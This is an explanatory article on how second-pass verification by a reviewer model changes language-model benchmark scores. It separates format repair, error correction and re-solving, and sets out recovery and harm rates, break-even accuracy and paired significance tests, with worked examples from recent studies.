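# Second-Pass Answer Verification in Language Model Benchmarks: What It Corrects, What It Hides and How to Measure It

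## What a second verification pass is and where it sits in a benchmark

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that evaluators use to measure how often a language model answers correctly. In the simplest setup, the model answers each question once, and a program or another model compares its answer with the known one, called the reference answer. Some evaluations add a second verification pass before this comparison. A second call, to the same model or a different one, reads the question and the first answer, then either keeps that answer or writes a new one. Only the answer this call returns is scored. The pass often raises the score, but several different events within it can produce the extra points, and evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which of them did.

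The second verification pass comes from research on improving model output, not on measurement. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output without further training. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, extended the idea to agents by storing written reflections for later attempts (both methods are described in Ning, Li and Yu, *Revision or Re-Solving?*, 2026). In later experiments, models often failed to improve their own reasoning this way without outside feedback.

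### One question through the pipeline

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) includes a short example. The question is how many natural numbers below 1000 have exactly three positive divisors. Only the square of a prime has exactly three (the divisors of p² are 1, p and p²), so the answer is the number of primes whose square is below 1000. These are the 11 primes up to 31, and the reference answer is 11.

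The first model, the generator, is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Its prompt contains the problem and an instruction to end with a single final answer, boxed using the typesetting language LaTeX. Llama finds the right method but lists only the primes below 31, when it should have included 31 as well, and answers 10. The whole response, including the reasoning and the boxed 10, is the candidate answer.

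The verifier is Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from Alibaba. Its prompt contains the problem again, Llama's full response, and a warning that the proposed solution may be right or wrong. The verifier's task is to keep a correct solution or repair a faulty one, and in both cases to return a complete solution with one boxed answer. Qwen3-8B correctly works out the bound as 31.62 and notes that 31 is allowed. But it then writes out a list that stops at 29, as Llama's did, and answers 10. Without Llama's draft in its prompt, the same model answers 11.

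Next, a program extracts the final answer from the verifier's response, here by reading the contents of the box. The grader, also a program in this study, then checks whether 10 and 11 are mathematically equivalent. They are not, so the question scores 0. The benchmark score is the share of questions that score 1.

| Component | What it reads | What it returns here | Has the reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
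| Generator | The question | A solution ending in 10 | No |
| Verifier | The question and the candidate answer | A new solution ending in 10 | No |
| Extraction | The verifier's solution | 10 | No |
| Grader | The extracted 10 and the reference 11 | A score of 0 | Yes |

The last column is the one to check in any unfamiliar set-up. The verifier must judge the generator's draft using only the information the generator had, which is the question. If the verifier's prompt included the reference answer, it could copy that answer, and the score would approach 100% whatever the generator had written.

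### Three things called a verifier

Much of the literature calls the grader a "verifier". *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit definition. Its verifier takes a question, a response and a reference answer. It collects the possible final answers in the response, picks the one that best fits the question, and returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not. The same model does both the extraction and the grading. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a model that does the same job, both for scoring benchmarks and for supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning.

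The usage is still current. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists as verifiers an exact string match, a program that compares mathematical expressions, a set of test cases for code, and a language model that receives the reference answer and replies yes or no. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, score two benchmarks with an "answer verifier", the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is also given the reference answer. On the 100 outputs they checked, its decisions always agreed with the official rule-based extraction. This is good evidence that it grades well, but the check didn't test whether a model can find errors without the reference.

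In other papers the verifier is a selector, which picks among answers without rewriting them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a verifier reads a problem and one proposed solution, then judges the solution correct or incorrect. The solver produces new solutions until the verifier accepts one, with a limit of ten attempts in the experiments. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a verifier that picks the best of several samples, which raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Like the verifier in the divisor example, a selector works without the reference answer, but unlike that verifier, it can only return an answer that some model has already written.

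In a second pass, the verifier rewrites the answer. Zhang and Shrestha call it a reviewer, as do Ning and colleagues. Because it writes the text that the grader will read, it can, unlike a selector, produce a right answer when every independent answer was wrong, or a wrong answer when every independent answer was right. Zhang and Shrestha measured both events across 48 pairs drawn from 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. When the stronger model of a pair did the reviewing, the first happened on 2.9% of questions and the second on 1.9%.

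### Why rewriting changes the thing measured

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The guide separates generating outputs, which covers prompts and model settings, from evaluating them, which covers scoring criteria and graders. Under this division, a verifier that rewrites answers belongs to generation, even though it runs after the model under test has finished.

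Graders can still distort scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that an extractor can give different scores to identical text, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the same training method scores differently in papers that use different graders. But a grader leaves the answers unchanged, so an evaluator who distrusts it can run a better one over the saved responses and get a better estimate of the same quantity. Replacing a rewriting verifier with a better one produces new answers, which changes the quantity being measured. A perfect grader would give the generator's true accuracy, while a perfect verifier would give 100% for any generator.

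A model that only extracts answers is a borderline case between measurement and verification. It is part of the measurement as long as it copies what the response states. If the response breaks off before reaching an answer and the model finishes the calculation, it is effectively acting as a verifier.

### Model score and system score

An evaluator may want a model score, which measures what the generator can do alone, or a system score, which measures what the generator and everything around it can do together. Under the International Network's guide, evaluators should make such choices in advance by defining the "measurement construct", the specific ability the evaluation is supposed to measure.

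A second pass is legitimate when the score is meant to describe a whole system. Someone who plans to run Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B checking its answers needs the accuracy of that combination. But the combined score is misleading as a measure of how good Llama-3.1-8B is at mathematics. In Zhang and Shrestha's mathematics experiments, review by Qwen3-8B added 33.2 points to Llama's accuracy, and Qwen3-8B answering alone scored 6.4 points above the reviewed result. Reporting the reviewed score as Llama's would credit Llama with what is mostly Qwen3-8B's ability.

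If a strong verifier answers without using the drafts, every generator paired with it gets about the same score, and a ranking of generators becomes noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of models that carry out tasks with tools. The software around the models made the decisive choices, and seven different models submitted byte-identical output. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) concludes that benchmarks of this kind have to specify the whole system under evaluation, not just the model. The same argument largely applies to a two-call pipeline, because the verifier is also a component outside the generator that can determine the answer.

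Some benchmark organisations already distinguish the two scores. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract puzzle tests, gives models the tasks in its first two test sets directly, without software that would let them work as agents. For its third, interactive set, it may test a model under two software set-ups, and it labels and reports those results separately because they "answer different evaluation questions". Its 2025 results show why the labels matter. ARC Prize reports that on the second test set the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while a refinement system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task. The 54% is the score of Poetiq's system, not of Gemini 3 Pro alone, and the 16-point gap does not measure the benefit of refinement because the two results rest on different models.

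The line is less clear when the generator and verifier are the same model, because all the ability belongs to the model under test. The International Network's guide encourages evaluators to adjust prompts and settings so that a model shows what it can do, which is called capability elicitation. A self-review step could reasonably count as elicitation, but it still uses two calls, so a comparison with another model is fair only if that model also gets a second call.

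### Where points come from and where they go

A second pass can raise the score in three ways, and they differ in how much they reveal about the generator.

The first is format repair. The candidate answer was right but in a form the grader could not recognise, and the verifier rewrote it in a form the grader accepts. In examples from *xVerify*, a rule-based grader may fail to match "one hundred" with "100", or "alpha" with the Greek letter. Points from format repair arguably belong to the generator, because its answer was already right. A better extractor would have recovered these points without a second pass, and without the risk of another model changing the answer.

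The verifier can also correct a real error by finding the faulty step in the draft, fixing it, and using the rest of the draft to reach the right answer. In the divisor example, it would have noticed that 31 was missing from Llama's list and added it. Most people probably imagine this when they hear that a model's answers were verified. The generator and the verifier share credit for the answer, because the verifier repaired a solution that came mostly from the generator.

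Finally, the verifier may ignore the draft and solve the question itself. This is re-solving, and it carries no information about the generator. Ning and colleagues found a clear example on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini alone got 33.3% right, and the score rose to 87.4% when Gemini Flash revised its answers. But Gemini Flash got 89.9% without a draft, so the gain need not reflect error correction.

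For a single question, it can be impossible to tell correction from re-solving. The final answer is right in both cases, and a verifier that could have solved the problem alone may still have reached the answer by checking the draft. Zhang and Shrestha accept this limit. They sort by outcome, so they credit a right answer to the verifier's own ability whenever the verifier also gives that answer alone. This probably understates genuine correction somewhat, but allowing for that would hardly change the conclusion in a case like GPQA, where the pair did slightly worse than the verifier by itself.

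A verification pass can lose points in two ways. The more obvious is that the verifier replaces a right answer with a wrong one, either because it finds a mistake where there was none or because it loses track of the reasoning while rewriting. The loss can be large when the verifier is weaker than the model it checks. In Zhang and Shrestha's programming tests, review by Llama-3.2-3B lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 12.0 points.

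The other loss occurs when the verifier agrees with a correct answer but returns it in a form that the extraction program cannot read, for instance without the box or in a response that hits the length limit before the final line. The effect on the score depends on an easily overlooked rule for handling unreadable answers. Zhang and Shrestha use the generator's answer whenever they cannot parse the reviewer's, which keeps most of these failures out of their results. *Who Should Verify?* (2026), which covers 24,000 reviews by small commercial models such as GPT-5.4-mini, gives a malformed answer no credit, so the score can fall from 1 to 0 even when the verifier agrees with a correct answer.

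## Separating format repair from changes of answer

Better extraction can recover the points that come from format repair, so an evaluator should first improve the extraction and rescore the generator's saved responses. Subtracting this new score from the score after verification gives the gain that better extraction does not recover. The evaluator can then compare each remaining answer before and after the rewrite to see whether the verifier changed the content of the answer.

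### How pattern matching misses a right answer

Most benchmark software finds answers with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The model is instructed to end with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", and the pattern captures the text after it. The software then compares the captured text with the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions it may require an exact match, while for mathematics it often parses both expressions and tests whether they are equal.

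A correct answer can be lost in parsing or in matching, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In a parsing failure, the pattern finds no answer. For example, Llama-3 1B correctly explained an abbreviation from a passage but left out the required phrase. In a matching failure, the pattern finds the answer but the comparison rejects it. Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem whose reference answer is 45, but it put LaTeX box commands around the number it wrote after the required phrase.

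A pattern can also capture the wrong text, and counting unreadable answers won't reveal this error. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) compared ways of combining several models' answers. A common shortcut, taking the last capital letter in a response as the chosen option, works for "The answer is C." but picks up a stray letter from a long justification. With this shortcut, three methods scored below 25% on four-option questions, worse than random guessing. Stan and Napoletano recommend treating any below-chance score as a sign of broken extraction.

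A model's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of pattern. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the patterns of three evaluation frameworks to Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and got scores of 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2%. The paper's own extractor gave 80.2%. Under the framework that gave 2.2%, a second pass that only restated each answer in the expected form could appear to add 78 points without correcting any answers.

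### How many points extraction costs

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide the broadest measurement. They ran 36 open-weight models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering multiple choice, finding an answer in a passage, and mathematics. In every prompt, they instructed the model to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then scored the same responses twice, once with patterns and comparison rules and once with a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, given the question, the response and the reference answer.

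To check the model's labels, 11 people independently labelled 3,212 responses and agreed with the model on 97.5%. A third of the 80 disagreements were over answers that could reasonably be marked either way. This agreement is high enough to use the model's labels as the standard here, because the pattern-matching errors they reveal are often ten times larger than the 2.5% disagreement.

The gap between the two scores splits into points lost in parsing and points lost in matching. Four results from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show how different the causes can be:

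| Model and task group | Pattern score minus label score | Due to parsing | Due to matching | Average change in rank among 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B, passages | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |

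Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the required phrase but still fell about 18 places, because what it wrote after the phrase did not match the reference. It fell 26 places on GPQA but only one on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Gemma-3 4B rose mostly because other models fell. Monitoring only the share of unreadable answers would have revealed the problem with Llama-3 70B but not the one with Qwen-3 32B.

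The share of unreadable answers can also overstate how many points a model loses to parsing. On mathematics, Qwen-3 32B gave an unreadable answer about 20% of the time but lost only 2.6 points to parsing, because most of those responses did not contain a right answer. Grading errors also occasionally inflate a score, so repairing the grader can lower it. For Llama-3 1B on GPQA, the comparison step added 5.8 points by accepting answers that the labelling model rejected.

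These figures come only from open-weight models, many of them small, and commercial models may lose much less. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numeric values in Norwegian law, offers limited evidence for this. It reports that a more tolerant parser could read 113 of the 604 previously unreadable answers from NB-Llama 8B, but no additional answers from the commercial models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6.

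### Fixing extraction without changing the answer

The repair that takes the least computation is a better comparison program. Chen and colleagues describe four steps for mathematical answers: fix small syntax errors, convert both expressions to a common notation, simplify the algebra and align the units. If the results are identical, the answers are equivalent. For symbols, they convert different character codes and fonts to a standard form. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (Powers, Seum and Slhoub, 2026) uses a similar approach without any model. Its program looks for the required marker, falls back on boxed expressions, numbers and concluding phrases, then applies fixed rules for each type of answer to compare the result with the reference.

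Anyone can rerun rules and get the same result, but rules miss unusual phrasings. The rule-based program Math-Verify correctly judged 86.7% of the mathematics responses in Chen and colleagues' test set, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o and 96.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of their xVerify model. On a broader set that included new tasks and new models, even the smallest xVerify, with half a billion parameters, judged 95.5% of responses correctly, compared with 78.2% for the best rule-based framework.

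xFinder does only the extraction. It reads the question, the response and the range of permitted answers, but not the reference, and returns either the answer stated in the response or "no valid answer". If a response mentions several possible answers with no reasoning that leads to one of them, the correct output is "no valid answer". On 11 tasks absent from its training data, the smallest version extracted the right text 93.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the best framework and 69.6% for GPT-4.

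The same version of xFinder reached 97.5% when Yu and colleagues measured only whether each answer was correctly marked right or wrong. This measure is more forgiving because a wrong answer that is misread is usually still marked wrong. That may be fine for an ordinary benchmark score, but finding out whether a verifier changed an answer requires the answer itself, so extraction accuracy is the figure to check.

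An evaluator can also keep the patterns and call a model only on responses from which they fail to extract an answer. Stan and Napoletano did this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The responses came from Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which one model combines the responses of several others. After they replaced the capital-letter shortcut with a stricter parser, 227 answers still had no identifiable option. One response gave "the authority to coin money" where the option read "Coining money". Stan and Napoletano sent these answers and the option texts to GPT-4.1-nano, which could return a letter or NONE.

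The model matched 65 of the 227 responses to an option, and accuracy rose from 0.605 to 0.640. The other 162 were empty, off-topic or otherwise did not commit to an option, and were still marked wrong. If the figures cover all three runs of the 500 questions, the rise amounts to about 52 more correct answers, so around a fifth of the 65 recovered answers were wrong. This is reassuring because an extractor that copies faithfully should recover wrong answers as well as right ones.

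Calling a model only on responses that the patterns can't parse won't repair matching failures. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this with a small classifier they had trained to compare responses with references. On multiple choice, patterns alone agreed with the labels 88.8% of the time. Using the classifier only where parsing had failed raised agreement to 90.5%, while using it on every response raised it to 97.7%. An evaluator who uses the model only as a fallback should therefore also check a sample of the answers that the patterns parsed but marked wrong.

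### A pass that may change only the format

The first step is to read a sample of the responses that the parser could not read, and *norregel* shows a workable way to do this. The AI agent Claude Code read 30 such responses from each of three language models, without access to the reference answers, and sorted them into refusals, answers with no value, single values in an unrecognised format, answers with several values, and everything else. For NB-Llama 8B, 9 of the 30 (30%) were single values in an unrecognised format, which exceeded the 20% threshold for revising the parser. Thirty responses are too few to estimate the true share precisely (the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 49%), but they are enough to show that the parser needs work.

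After the revision, the evaluator rescores the saved candidate answers and records the new score. *norregel* kept its original score as the headline result because it had derived the new parsing rules from the same answers it rescored. It is cleaner to write the rules using one part of the data and apply them unchanged to the rest.

If unreadable answers remain, a format-only pass can handle them by having a model copy each answer into the required form. A suitable instruction might be: "Copy the final answer stated in this text as a single integer. Do not solve, correct or complete anything. If the text does not state one final answer, return NONE."

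An instruction alone does not stop a capable model from correcting a mistake it notices, so it is safer to withhold the question as well. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, does this for yes-or-no questions. When the parser cannot find a yes or a no at the start of a response, Claude Haiku 4.5 is given only the response to classify. Without the sentence whose grammar is in question, it has little opportunity to answer for the other model. Fewer than 2% of responses needed this step, and a manual check of about 50 per language found no errors. One weakness is that the prompt permits only "Yes" or "No", so the classifier must choose one even when the response is unclear. A third option for unclear responses would avoid this.

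Withholding the question seems to make little difference on some tasks. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their classifier without it, agreement with the labels fell from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice and did not change on mathematics. On questions about passages, it fell from 89.2% to 84.2%, presumably because a short answer taken from a passage is hard to interpret without the question. Their classifier compared answers with a reference rather than copying them, so the experiment supports the design only indirectly.

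### Comparing and labelling the rewrites

After repairing extraction, the evaluator can examine the full verifier by extracting the answers from each candidate and its rewrite and comparing the two. Comparing each only with the reference would miss every case where the verifier replaced one wrong answer with another. A matcher such as xVerify can make the comparison if it is given the candidate answer in place of the reference, although Chen and colleagues did not test that use. Extraction errors will make some unchanged answers look changed, so a person should read the pairs flagged as different.

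Each rewrite then gets one of three labels. It is a format change if both versions say the same thing, and a change of substance if the candidate gave an answer and the rewrite says something else. If the candidate gave no answer and the rewrite supplies one, it is a forced guess. Here are six examples:

| Candidate answer | Rewrite | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 inside a LaTeX box | 45 | Format | The number is the same |
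| "the authority to coin money" | The letter of the option "Coining money" | Format | The candidate names this option in other words |
| Between 10 and 12 | 11 | Substance | The candidate also allowed other values |
| Juvenile idiopathic arthritis | Osteosarcoma | Substance | These are different diseases |
| Postpartum haemorrhage with coagulopathy | Postpartum haemorrhage | Substance | The rewrite drops a clotting disorder |
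| "I cannot determine this" | 1912 | Forced guess | The candidate gave no answer |

The range and the abstention are invented, and the other candidate answers come from the studies in this section. The range is easy to mislabel as a format repair. If the question requires a single number, reducing "between 10 and 12" to 11 is a change of answer, because the generator never gave 11. It would be a format repair if the candidate answer had been "between 10 and 12, most likely 11". Shortening an answer can also change its substance, as the haemorrhage example shows.

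The labels don't depend on whether the rewrite is right. The change to osteosarcoma corrected a wrong diagnosis, and dropping the clotting disorder made a right one wrong, but both are changes of substance. Forced guesses need a separate label because, when abstentions already score zero, guessing can raise the score but not lower it. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records every response as an answer, an abstention, a refusal or a parsing error, which makes it easy to count the rewrites that move a question from abstention to answer.

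The two diagnoses come from a real answer-completion step. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested a clinical model adapted from Gemma 4 31B on 434 descriptions of maternal and child-health cases, arranged in 217 pairs. A pair scores only if the model diagnoses both cases correctly. In 94 cases, the model's first response contained no usable diagnosis, usually because it was still reasoning when it reached the length limit. The evaluation software then ended the reasoning and had the same model continue with an answer in a fixed data format.

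To see what the continuation added, Adewuyi and colleagues wrote rules to extract the last diagnosis stated in the unfinished reasoning. The rules found one in 75 of the 94 cases, and the continuation returned the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75. The comparison ignored only differences in capitalization and punctuation, so it counted synonyms as changes and may understate the true agreement. In the other 19 cases, the rules found no stated diagnosis, but the continuation always supplied one. These cases are worth checking for forced guesses, although the rules may have missed a stated diagnosis in some of them.

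With the original parser, 98 of the 217 pairs were right. Extracting the stated diagnoses raised this to 129, and the continuation reached 138. Of the 40 pairs that the continuation gained, 30 could be recovered without generating more text. Someone who saw only the rise from 98 to 138 might have credited all of it to better reasoning.

The same labels apply to agents that end by reformatting their own work. GAIA, a benchmark of practical assistant tasks, requires short factual answers, so an agent built for it may use a last model call to reduce a long record of searches and notes to a few words. Whether that call is format repair depends on its prompt. If the model sees the whole record and must always give its best answer, it can draw a new conclusion or turn "not found" into a guess. If it sees only the agent's stated answer and may report that no answer was given, it has much less opportunity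 to do either.

### Whether format belongs in the score

Researchers disagree about whether a model should get the point for a right answer in the wrong form. Yu and colleagues argue that a benchmark of knowledge or reasoning should not penalise a failure to follow instructions, and they even call it unreasonable to count an irrelevant response as an error. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues take the milder position that following a format is an important ability but should not distort a measurement of something else.

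Strict formats can also interfere with the ability being tested. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed models to write only the final answer line, average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1%, compared with 73.6% when the models could reason first. Besides removing untidy formatting, the strict instruction removed the models' working, which probably explains most of the drop.

The case for counting format in the score is strongest when another program will use the answer. Software that needs a number cannot use a paragraph, however accurate, and a model that never finishes its answer has failed its user, whatever its reasoning contained. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes its remaining parsing failures, such as contradictory answers and endless repetition, as genuine problems with the models. But it excludes those responses from the accuracy calculation, which seems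 inconsistent with that description. If a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly and gives 10 unreadable answers, excluding the unreadable answers gives 80% accuracy, while counting them as wrong gives 72%. Powers and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong but report them separately from other errors, so a reader can see which problem a low score reflects.

The choice can reverse a comparison. In the *MamaReason* experiment, the model got 53.5% of pairs right when it answered directly and 45.2% when it reasoned first under a length limit, so reasoning appeared to hurt. When Adewuyi and colleagues scored the diagnoses already stated in the unfinished reasoning, the second figure rose to 59.4%. Reasoning's advantage is uncertain (exact test, p = 0.06), but its apparent harm came from answers the model had not delivered before reaching the limit. The 45.2% is the relevant figure for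 a hospital that needs a usable answer within that limit, while the 59.4% is more relevant to a researcher studying whether reasoning helps the model reach a diagnosis.

For most question-answering benchmarks, the better default is to give credit for a clearly stated answer in any form and report the rate of format failures beside the score. Scoring format after a second pass is the worst option, because it hides the generator's formatting failures, so the score no longer measures that ability, and it lets another model change the answers.

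## Counting the answers a verifier repairs and breaks

Once extraction works, an evaluator can score each candidate answer and its rewrite with the same grader, then count the questions in each of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right (repaired by the verifier), and right then wrong (broken by the verifier).

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports how many answers Llama-3.1-70B repaired and broke on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model answered each question and then reviewed its own answer without any new information, so it was both generator and verifier.

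| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Wrong before review | 122 | 227 | 349 |
| Total | 2,884 | 386 | 3,270 |

The review lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 88.2%, a net loss of 37 correct answers. It changed 281 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, more than seven times the net loss.

### Recovery, harm and net gain

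The recovery rate R is the share of initially wrong answers that the second pass makes right, here 122 out of 349, or 35.0%. The harm rate H is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong, here 159 out of 2,921, or 5.4%. The second pass lowered the score even though R is much higher than H, because about eight times as many answers were initially right as wrong.

The initial accuracy A connects the two rates to the score. A share 1 − A of the questions start out wrong, and the verifier repairs a fraction R of them, which adds (1 − A)R to the score. A share A start out right, and it breaks a fraction H of those, which subtracts AH:

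net gain = (1 − A)R − AH

For Llama-3.1-70B, repairs added 3.73 points and breaks subtracted 4.86, for a net change of −1.13. The formula always matches the observed change exactly because it only adds up the table's entries.

Other papers use different names for these rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls R the critique score and reports 1 − H, the share of right answers kept, as the confidence level. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calls R and H the correction and corruption rates.

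Evaluators need the answers to each question to calculate R and H, but many papers publish only the total scores before and after review. Reitich works out what can be learned from the totals in a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong before the review, so it repaired between 0 and 9 answers and broke eight more than it repaired, or between 8 and 17. The recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

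### Why a verifier can turn harmful as scores rise

The net gain is zero when (1 − A)R = AH. Solving for A gives the break-even accuracy:

break-even accuracy = R / (R + H)

The verifier raises the score if the model's initial accuracy is below the break-even point and lowers it if the accuracy is above. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the break-even point is 34.96 / (34.96 + 5.44), or about 86.5%. The model started at 89.3%, so the review lowered its score.

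The next table applies the same two rates to other initial accuracies. Apart from the 89.3% row, these are calculations and not results.

| Initial accuracy | Points from repairs | Points lost to breaks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14.0 | 3.3 | +10.7 |
| 75% | 8.7 | 4.1 | +4.7 |
| 89.3% | 3.7 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 5.2 | −3.4 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 5.4 | −5.0 |

The verifier performs equally well in every row. As generators approach saturation on a benchmark, the verifier has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to break. At 95% accuracy, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a verifier that breaks more than one right answer in 19 (5.3%) lowers the score even if it repairs every error, as Reitich points out. Llama's harm rate on BoolQ is just above that limit.

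A benchmark score weights a repair and a break equally, but a user may not. If breaking a right answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one, the break-even becomes R / (R + 2H). In this example, it falls from 86.5% to about 76%.

In practice, R and H change with the generator. The errors a strong model still makes may be harder to repair, which would lower R and therefore the break-even. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. This is some evidence for the effect, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

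The harm rate can also fall, sometimes far enough to keep the second pass useful. Near saturation, a low harm rate matters much more than a high recovery rate. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K tests, GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, repaired 23.9% of its errors, broke 3.2% of its right answers and lost 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-72B started at 95.7% and repaired only 7.5% of its errors, but it broke just 0.1% of its right answers. That put its break-even accuracy near 99%, and it gained 0.2 points.

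Rates measured on one set of questions can also give inaccurate predictions of accuracy on another. Reitich estimated R and H for small open-weight models on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, then used them to predict accuracy on new problems. In one pairing of models, the predictions were off by about 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same, and by about 7 points on average when all the problems came from a single level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the 7-point error to about 4 points.

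How many correct answers a verifier breaks also depends on its inputs. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model. The break-even is therefore a useful warning that a pass which helped last year's models may hurt this year's, but the evaluator has to measure R and H again to find out.

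### Testing whether the change is real

Llama-3.1-70B's net loss was 37 answers out of 3,270, which could be chance. McNemar's test is the standard way to check this when comparing two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same questions. It uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong, because the others don't affect the difference between the scores.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, describes the exact form of the test. If the verifier were just as likely to break an answer as to repair one, the 281 changed answers should split like 281 fair coin tosses, with about 140 on each side and a standard deviation of 8.4. The observed split was 159 to 122. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03).

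With this many changes, a quick approximation works equally well. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, where b and c are the two counts of changed answers:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (37 − 1)² / 281 = 4.61

Comparing 4.61 with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom again gives p ≈ 0.03.

The test needs enough changed answers. If only five answers change and the verifier breaks all five, the exact p-value is 0.06, so no result based on five or fewer changes can reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The test also needs separate counts of repairs and breaks. The published totals in the GPT-4 example fit both 8 breaks with no repairs (p = 0.008) and 17 breaks with 9 repairs (p = 0.17).

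A verifier can change many results and still produce a high p-value. One that repaired 140 answers and broke 141 would show no significant net effect, although it had changed the result on 281 questions.

A confidence interval is usually more informative than a p-value, because it also shows how large the change might be. To calculate one, give each question +1 if the verifier repaired it, −1 if the verifier broke it and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the net gain, and its standard error for n questions is:

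standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(281 − 0.4) / 3,270 = 0.51 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of −1.13, so it runs from about −2.1 to −0.1 points. Zhang gets the same interval by bootstrapping, redrawing the questions at random many times and recalculating the change each time. The data are consistent with a loss anywhere from trivial to about two points, but not easily with a gain.

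### Why independent error bars miss the loss

A common mistake is to check whether the two scores' separate error bars overlap, or to combine the errors as if the scores came from different sets of questions. The standard errors are 0.54 and 0.56 points, which the usual formula for independent samples combines into √(0.54² + 0.56²) = 0.78 points. The resulting interval, −2.7 to +0.4, includes zero, and the p-value rises to about 0.15. Someone using this method would conclude that the review had made no detectable difference.

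The independent formula allows for the possibility that one score came from an easier set of questions. The paired calculation removes this source of uncertainty because both scores come from the same questions. In this example, the independent formula would require about 2.3 times as many questions for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance for this reason. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise, but with pairing, a 1.1-point change was just about detectable here.

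Readers of a published score often lack the individual answers needed to calculate the paired standard error. They can use the standard error of a single score as an estimate, because Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the two are usually close across a very large number of model pairs. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimate is 0.54 points and the actual value is 0.51. The estimate is too high when a verifier changes very few answers. For example, Olmo-3.1-32B changed the correctness of only 136 BoolQ answers, and its paired standard error is 0.36 points, compared with an estimate of 0.61.

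These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often include several questions about one passage, and a verifier that misreads the passage may break the answers to all of them. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related questions instead. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error of a model's score three times as large.

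### What repeated runs add

The interval for Llama-3.1-70B comes from one run. Zhang notes that it leaves out uncertainty from the sampling of answers, the choice of prompt and the choice of which run to report. The bootstrap resamples the questions without rerunning the model. If the verifier breaks the answers to two questions in this run, they look identical in the table, even if it would break one every time and the other only once in ten attempts.

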